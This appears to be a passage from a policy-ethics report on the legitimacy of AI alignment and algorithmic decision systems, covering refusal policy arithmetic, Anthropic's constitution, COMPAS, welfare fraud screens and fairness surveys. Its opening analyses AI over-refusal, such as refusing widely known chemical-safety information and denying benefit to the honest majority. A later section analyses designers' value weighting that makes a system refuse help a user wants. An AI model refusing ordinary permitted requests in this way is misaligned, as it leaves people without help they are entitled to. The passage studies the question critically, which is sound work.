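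Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and ten of them want to hurt someone. A refusal looks prudent if one imagines a single suspicious stranger. As a policy, it denies a safety warning to 990 people and treats them as suspects. Let b be the share of people who would misuse the answer, H the harm that each of them would do because of it, and B the benefit to each of the others. Answering is the better policy if

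(1 − b)B > bH

If 1% of the people asking would misuse the answer, refusing makes sense only when the harm per misuser is more than 99 times the benefit per honest person. The danger of mixing bleach and ammonia is printed on the bottle, so explaining it adds very little harm. Refusing to give detailed instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands would make sense even if almost everyone who asked were harmless.

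This applies the arithmetic of fraud screening to refusals instead of flags, and it corrects the same mistake of judging each decision without considering the base rate. It also suits a model that gives similar answers to millions of people, because the model's errors are correlated, as the Dutch errors were.

The formula still leaves out T. A nurse who gets a refusal may stop asking, or she may learn that the model answers more freely when people invent a reason. If enough people invent reasons, stated reasons become worthless as evidence, and the model has less information for deciding how to treat the next nurse. A policy that accounted for this would refuse somewhat less often than the formula suggests. But a model that handles one conversation at a time can seldom detect who gave up or started lying, so its developer would have to look for the pattern across conversations.

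Anthropic's constitution does fairly well on familiarity. Anthropic explains that the previous version was a list of standalone principles, and that the current one gives reasons because models need to understand them to use good judgement in new situations. People outside the company can also read and dispute those reasons.

Integration is the weak point, because Anthropic wrote the rules and, in the same document, describes Claude as central to its commercial success. Abiri proposes an alternative he calls public constitutional AI, in which a political community adopts and revises the rules through its own public procedures, and anyone can audit the model against them.

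Anthropic has tried a modest form of public participation. Roughly 1,100 people used Polis, a website for voting on short statements, to say what rules an AI should follow (Anthropic, 2023). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups, but participants largely agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles that it could train a model on, some of which overlapped with its existing constitution.

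The consensus is encouraging, though it is probably due in part to how the principles were worded. Few people would vote against choosing the response that is "most fair and impartial", or the one closest to the truth. They are more likely to disagree about what counts as fair, or about what the model should do when a truthful answer would help someone cause harm. Like the Participation Council, the participants were advisers, since Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into principles and whether to use the result.

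## Whether AI alignment should aim at legitimacy

Anthropic asked the public what rules its model should follow, then decided itself what to do with the answers. Whether that is good enough depends on the goal of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as they should. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) splits this work into a technical problem, how to make a system follow a set of constraints, and a normative problem, what those constraints should be. Training a model on a constitution solves only the technical problem, because either a few experts or a whole electorate could have written it.

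People who work on the normative problem disagree about whether legitimacy should be part of the answer. They also sometimes talk past one another, because some mean perceived legitimacy and others mean normative legitimacy.

### Legitimacy as a means

The least demanding view is that designers should care about perceived legitimacy because their systems will fail without it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that most institutions need people to see them as broadly sharing society's values, and that people who don't will find ways to resist, notably through the law. In *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Purves and Davis describe how distrust can grow over time. When people distrust the police, fewer witnesses come forward, so the police solve fewer crimes, which gives people another reason to distrust them.

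This argument relies on almost no moral theory. Even an engineer who only wants to catch fraud has a reason to care what claimants think. The strength of that reason depends on how many people stop claiming benefits or cooperating with police because of an automated system, and there is little evidence about that. An operator who needs nothing from the affected people, or who can keep them uninformed, has no such reason.

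Few philosophers think legitimacy is only a means. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, agree that public belief in legitimacy is useful to operators. It is also useful to activists, who can threaten a company with the loss of public support, as they did over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. But Stone and Mittelstadt think this belief is at best a rough guide to whether power is rightful. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until people learned of their misconduct. The usefulness of public belief therefore gives most designers a reason to pay attention to it, but not to make it their goal.

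### Legitimacy as part of alignment

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that legitimacy matters because AI systems give some people power over others. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about power: what its holders use it for, how they exercise it, and who has the right to hold it. The accuracy of a fraud screen is relevant only to the first question.

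One objection is that most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain, so perhaps people should choose accurate decisions over explainable ones. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and kind dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow just because he is a dictator. He also thinks medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials and doctors usually want what their patients want. But if a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts a rearrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been rearrested if released.

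Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether power is rightful. Suppose a town uses a secret system to choose 100 litter constables and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town intended to authorise her, but nobody can tell her apart from an impostor, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority.

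Engineers therefore have to build systems that let them show which rules and data were used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised it. Lazar doesn't think citizens need to understand the inner workings of the model.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) reaches a similar view by considering disagreement. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel looks instead for principles, such as human rights, that people could accept for different reasons. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, similarly criticizes the popular idea that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. He thinks it gives too little guidance and rests on the wrong kind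 of justification.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt that imposing values in this way is always coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket, provided she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. This would change if the assistant became the only practical way to buy food. A benefit claimant already has no alternative, since she can't take her claim to a different welfare agency.

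They also suggest that experts might be able to justify their choices even when unsure what is right. One method is to choose the action with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose designers think there is a 70% chance that a kind of help is worth +10 and a 30% chance that it is seriously wrong, worth −40. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so their system refuses to help.

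Gabriel had already raised a problem with methods like this. A user might reasonably put the chance that the help is wrong at only 10%. The result would then be +5, so she would want the system to help. The calculation accounts for the designers' own doubts but not for their disagreement with her.

A vote would take her view into account, but someone would first have to choose the voting rules, and people could disagree about those too. It is still unclear how to choose a fair procedure without already having one. The case for including legitimacy in alignment is strongest where people can't go elsewhere, as with governments and monopolies.

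### Legitimacy as a separate aim

Abiri separates the question of whether an AI system has the right objectives (alignment) from whether those who set them had the right to do so (legitimacy). He wants regulators to pursue legitimacy as a separate aim, through the kinds of institutions described in the previous section.

Two cities could run the same software on the same data and get the same decisions, even if an elected council debated and approved the rules in one and a contractor chose them while installing the program in the other. Testing the software would not reveal this difference, but only the first city's residents had any say. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly argues that authority has to answer to people and that no metric or technical property can take their place. It uses the term "authoritarian efficiency" for government that is technically coherent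 but that nobody can justify to the governed.

Stone and Mittelstadt give a real example of such a transfer of power. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention decisions that had previously belonged to the state.

Abiri also thinks companies can't solve the problem by copying public institutions. A body like Meta's Oversight Board may make moderation fairer, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. The same objection applies to a constitution that an AI company writes for its own model.

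His main historical evidence is weaker. He argues that social media succeeded technically, because it gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, but still lost legitimacy. Many critics would say feeds designed to maximise engagement were badly aligned from the start. If so, people may have been angry about the objectives, not only about who set them.

The division of labour between engineers and institutions is also not clean. A law can entitle people to a review, but reviewers can do little if the system keeps no records. Lazar's requirements would give engineers much of the work that Abiri's institutions depend on. Abiri and Lazar also mean different things by legitimacy, since Abiri is concerned with what people believe and Lazar with whether power is rightful.

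Some of their disagreement is therefore just about how broadly to use the word "alignment". Both positions imply that training a model can't give its developer the right to govern, but neither settles what a developer should do when no legitimate body has made rules. Lazar points out that companies often govern online life because legislatures haven't. These companies could govern as well as they can or hold back, and either choice affects people who had no say in it.

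### Putting right outcomes first

A fourth group thinks systems should aim at right outcomes, and that public acceptance is poor evidence that an outcome is right. Lazar cites the philosopher Richard Arneson as a defender of a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy, but Lazar rejects the idea that competence alone gives anyone the right to exercise power.

*Position* (2026), which urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, points out that majorities have often supported discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. It adds that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" reflects the preferences of whichever people the company paid to annotate its data. Written principles may be easier to dispute because the public can read them. The paper supports public participation but denies that a consensus must be correct.

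A result known as Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority is good evidence. Suppose people vote independently on a question with a right answer:

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority right, 1,001 voters | Majority right, 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 26% | 2% |

The majority in a large group is therefore very likely to be right if each person is slightly more reliable than a coin toss, and very likely to be wrong if each is slightly less reliable. Shared prejudices can make people worse than chance and their votes less independent. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original conditions. Later versions relax those conditions somewhat. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and people disagree about whether ethical questions have one.

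But experts can share mistakes too, as the Dutch judges did when they upheld the all-or-nothing rule for eight years. The outcome-first view is right that popularity doesn't make a system just, but it is much less helpful for deciding whose judgement to rely on instead, especially when the operator itself claims to know best.

### When people resent a fair system

Suppose a benefits office has always favoured the local ethnic majority. All 900 claimants from the majority cooperate with it, and all 100 from a minority refuse to. A new system then treats everyone equally. The minority starts cooperating, but 30% of the majority stop out of prejudice, so the number of people who cooperate falls from 900 to 730. An operator who cared only about total cooperation would bring back the discrimination.

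Lazar can avoid this result. He thinks people can't relate as equals if they can't tell whether others are treating them as equals. But he also thinks that a mistaken belief in unequal treatment doesn't by itself make the treatment unequal. Gabriel can avoid it too, because he looks for principles that people could agree on as free equals, and a demand for privileges would not qualify.

Abiri would have to say that the office faces a real legitimacy crisis. That description is correct, and it doesn't commit him to giving in. But moving the decision to a legislature that most people accept might just give control to the prejudiced majority's representatives, unless the law protected the minority.

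Purves and Davis accept that an institution can deserve trust and still lose legitimacy because people don't trust it, whatever their reason. This is plausible for perceived legitimacy. But if it were also true of normative legitimacy, bigots could take away a fair court's right to judge by refusing to trust it.

The case is therefore a strong objection to making acceptance the goal, but it doesn't help an operator identify which complaints come from prejudice. Operators also have an incentive to attribute too many complaints to prejudice. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot thought the Participation Council was too emotional to satisfy, but some of its objections were good.

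### When people accept an unjust system

People can also accept a system they should object to. Stone and Mittelstadt call one cause *embeddedness*. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less people want to re-examine it. Automated systems also seem objective, and trade secrecy makes them hard to check.

*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) describes a harder case than a malfunction. A mortgage lender's model predicts defaults accurately and complies with discrimination law. It rejects a single mother with career gaps caused by a lack of affordable childcare, and a couple from a neighbourhood with a history of racist lending. It also rejects someone who has the same credit risk but none of these disadvantages. By the usual standard, the model has treated like cases alike. But its predictions are accurate partly because past and present injustice made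 some applicants riskier, and each refusal helps keep their risk high.

An operator who wanted only cooperation would have no reason to worry if the applicants accepted their rejections. The outcome-first view allows a complaint only if it includes a theory of what lenders owe people whom others have disadvantaged. People who agree that the background is unjust might still think the government should fix it by providing childcare or better schools. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves say that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing the algorithm.

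One useful test is whether people would still accept a system if they knew how it worked. Acceptance of Flock's cameras was widespread for years, but it often ended when people learned who was searching the data. Passing this test wouldn't be enough to show that a system is just, since some people might learn all about the lending model and still not object. Gabriel argues that even widespread local support doesn't excuse oppressive practices. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a system is just, but how far a developer may override what well-informed people accept remains an open question.

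### When better statistics protect a bad institution

Improving an algorithm can make an unjust institution harder to challenge. The fairness textbook gives the example of facial analysis that makes more mistakes for some races than others. Equalising the error rates does not address the fear that the authorities will use the technology for oppression, and it may make the oppression more efficient.

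In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes a similar argument about software that screens job applicants. Companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. When reporters tested one video tool, the same applicant scored much higher with a bookshelf digitally added behind them. A tool like that could treat every group equally and still make people perform for a machine that can't assess their ability. Narayanan calls making such software fair "a bandage for a bandage", because the software covers up a hiring process that employers don't know how to repair.

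He applies the same reasoning to COMPAS. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even if the rates had been equal, people could still have asked whether a court should jail anyone for a crime it only expects them to commit.

But leaving a biased system alone while waiting for deeper reform also hurts people. Attention to bias can lead to changes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that had a gender bias, and a British police force changed its risk model over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, applicants went back to caseworkers who were also biased.

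A good audit therefore does not resolve the objections of people who dispute an institution's right to decide. It is much less certain whether small improvements delay bigger reforms, and Narayanan acknowledges that this is hard to test. Researchers could compare similar cities that fixed a disputed system with ones that scrapped it, and see which later changed the underlying policy.

### What a system owes to fraudsters and abusers

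Lazar argues that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, not just to the people a system makes decisions about. He is replying to the objection that if power must be justified to everyone under it, fraudsters seem to be owed an explanation of the fraud screen. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the operator can explain them privately to elected representatives. Lazar compares this to a military that explains its use of AI to its own country's representatives but not to the enemy.

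The comparison is a bad fit for welfare. A military usually knows who its enemies are, whereas four in five of the people flagged by the hypothetical fraud screen earlier in this report were honest. Those claimants need enough information to defend themselves, and a secret briefing for a parliamentary committee doesn't give them that. Elsewhere, Lazar agrees that people should be able to see the evidence behind an adverse decision and mount a defence.

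The same distinction applies to abusers. A man whom a platform has banned for harassing his former partner can reasonably expect to learn which rule he broke and to have someone hear his side, but his anger at the ban is not a reason to lift it.

Purves and Davis show why secrecy is a problem even when a system works well. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that had rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't examine the program's method because it was a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld his sentence. Even if the program was fair and more accurate than a judge, he had little evidence of it. Likewise, when a police department hides its data, outsiders can't tell whether the data is biased.

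One reply is that greater accuracy makes a court more competent, and competence is also part of deserving trust. A theory by the philosopher N. P. Adams, which Purves and Davis discuss, seems to support this. A hospital with no effective cancer treatments could be legitimate in the nineteenth century but not today, because much better alternatives now exist. By that standard, a court that refused a far more accurate tool might weaken its own legitimacy. Purves and Davis argue that the distrust caused by opaque tools makes institutions less effective. Whether that harm outweighs the gain in accuracy is an empirical question, and they don't measure either effect.

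They recommend regular outside audits, and suggest that public agencies could be required to buy only systems that auditors can examine. Audits would also help with fraud, because an auditor can check a rule without publishing it. The risk of gaming may therefore justify keeping some details from suspects, but not from everyone. Loomis would still have had to trust the auditor's findings, and people who distrust the courts may not trust the courts' auditors either.

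### When groups disagree about what is fair

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested how far agreement extends. They showed 1,193 Americans a short description of an algorithm that recommended either whom to interview for a job or which defendants to release on bail. In one version, the algorithm treated similar people equally regardless of their group. In another, it was *affirmative*, favouring groups that had historically faced discrimination, and in a third it favoured historically privileged groups. A fourth version didn't mention groups.

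People of every political leaning and race liked the equal version and disliked the one that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the equal version, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the one that favoured the privileged. For bail, participants from racial minorities and white participants split in the same way. The political split was statistically significant only for hiring, and the racial split only for bail.

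These differences were modest, accounting for about 2–3% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain. In the hiring study, political leaning predicted trust in and support for the affirmative algorithm more clearly than it predicted judgements of the algorithm's fairness.

Participants disagreed partly because they had different ideas about who was marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, and white participants in the bail study were less likely to do so. Telling participants that hiring or bail was historically unjust made no difference to their ratings. Lima and colleagues suggest that personal stories might work better, but didn't test this.

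Building the equal version because everyone likes it would give one side of the argument most of what it wants. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's lending model also treats people with the same credit risk equally, and they think it compounds injustice. Steingrüber and Baum raise a related worry, that whatever everyone can agree on may be too thin to regulate an AI system effectively.

Engineers can't avoid the disagreement by calling their adjustments technical. Narayanan cites a 2017 warning that many fairness fixes might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Amsterdam gave some past cases more weight depending on whether the applicant was Western, which could easily provoke the same objection.

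*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI should follow principles that people could fairly agree on, and notes that failing to agree matters less when a system has little effect on others. Two people can use writing assistants with different values, but two candidates for the same job can't each have a hiring system that puts them first, and a defendant can't choose the court's algorithm.

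An advantage of Abiri's view for decisions like these is that public institutions already have ways to decide when people disagree. The result may differ between countries. Lima and colleagues think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States but might be legal in the European Union. Someone who puts right outcomes first would have to say either that at least one of these legal systems is mistaken or that the countries' histories justify different rules.

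Given the study's findings, probably no version would satisfy everyone who thinks hard about past injustice. A vote can give people reason to respect a decision, but it is less clear why a minority that loses every vote should keep respecting the results.

### Whose recognition counts

In Lima and colleagues' bail study, the affirmative algorithm scored about as badly on average as the one that favoured the privileged. Two-thirds of the participants were white, so the average mostly reflected white opinion. A developer who used that average to measure legitimacy would have missed the split between white participants and the others.

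The problem is worse when the affected group is small. In a city of 500,000 people with 20,000 benefit claimants, a fraud screen could have 96% support even if every claimant opposed it. But asking only the claimants would leave out the people who pay for the benefits, and asking only defendants about bail would leave out possible victims of crime.

Philosophers focus on different groups. Stone and Mittelstadt define legitimacy as a relation between the people who make decisions and the people subject to them. Lazar gives priority to the whole political community. He thinks using power without authorisation wrongs everyone who had a right to decide who should hold it, even if the person subject to it got a justified result. Gabriel argues that justice requires particular attention to how some AI systems affect the worst-off.

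Lazar's three questions suggest one way to combine these claims, although he doesn't use them this way. The whole community, including taxpayers, could decide who may run a bail system. Defendants would have the strongest claim over how it treats them, including the right to see and challenge the evidence. The safety of possible victims would be one of the main tests of what the system achieves. This would stop taxpayers from voting away a defendant's right to a hearing and defendants from vetoing bail decisions altogether.

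Aiming at legitimacy wouldn't settle every conflict. If an AI system could prevent one more assault only by detaining ten more people who would have harmed nobody, someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

The case for aiming at legitimacy also assumes that the people a system makes decisions about belong to the community that authorises it. Smart Check's first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens, and many immigrants can't vote in national elections where they live. A parliament could approve such a system by a large majority without needing any votes from the people it was most likely to investigate by mistake.
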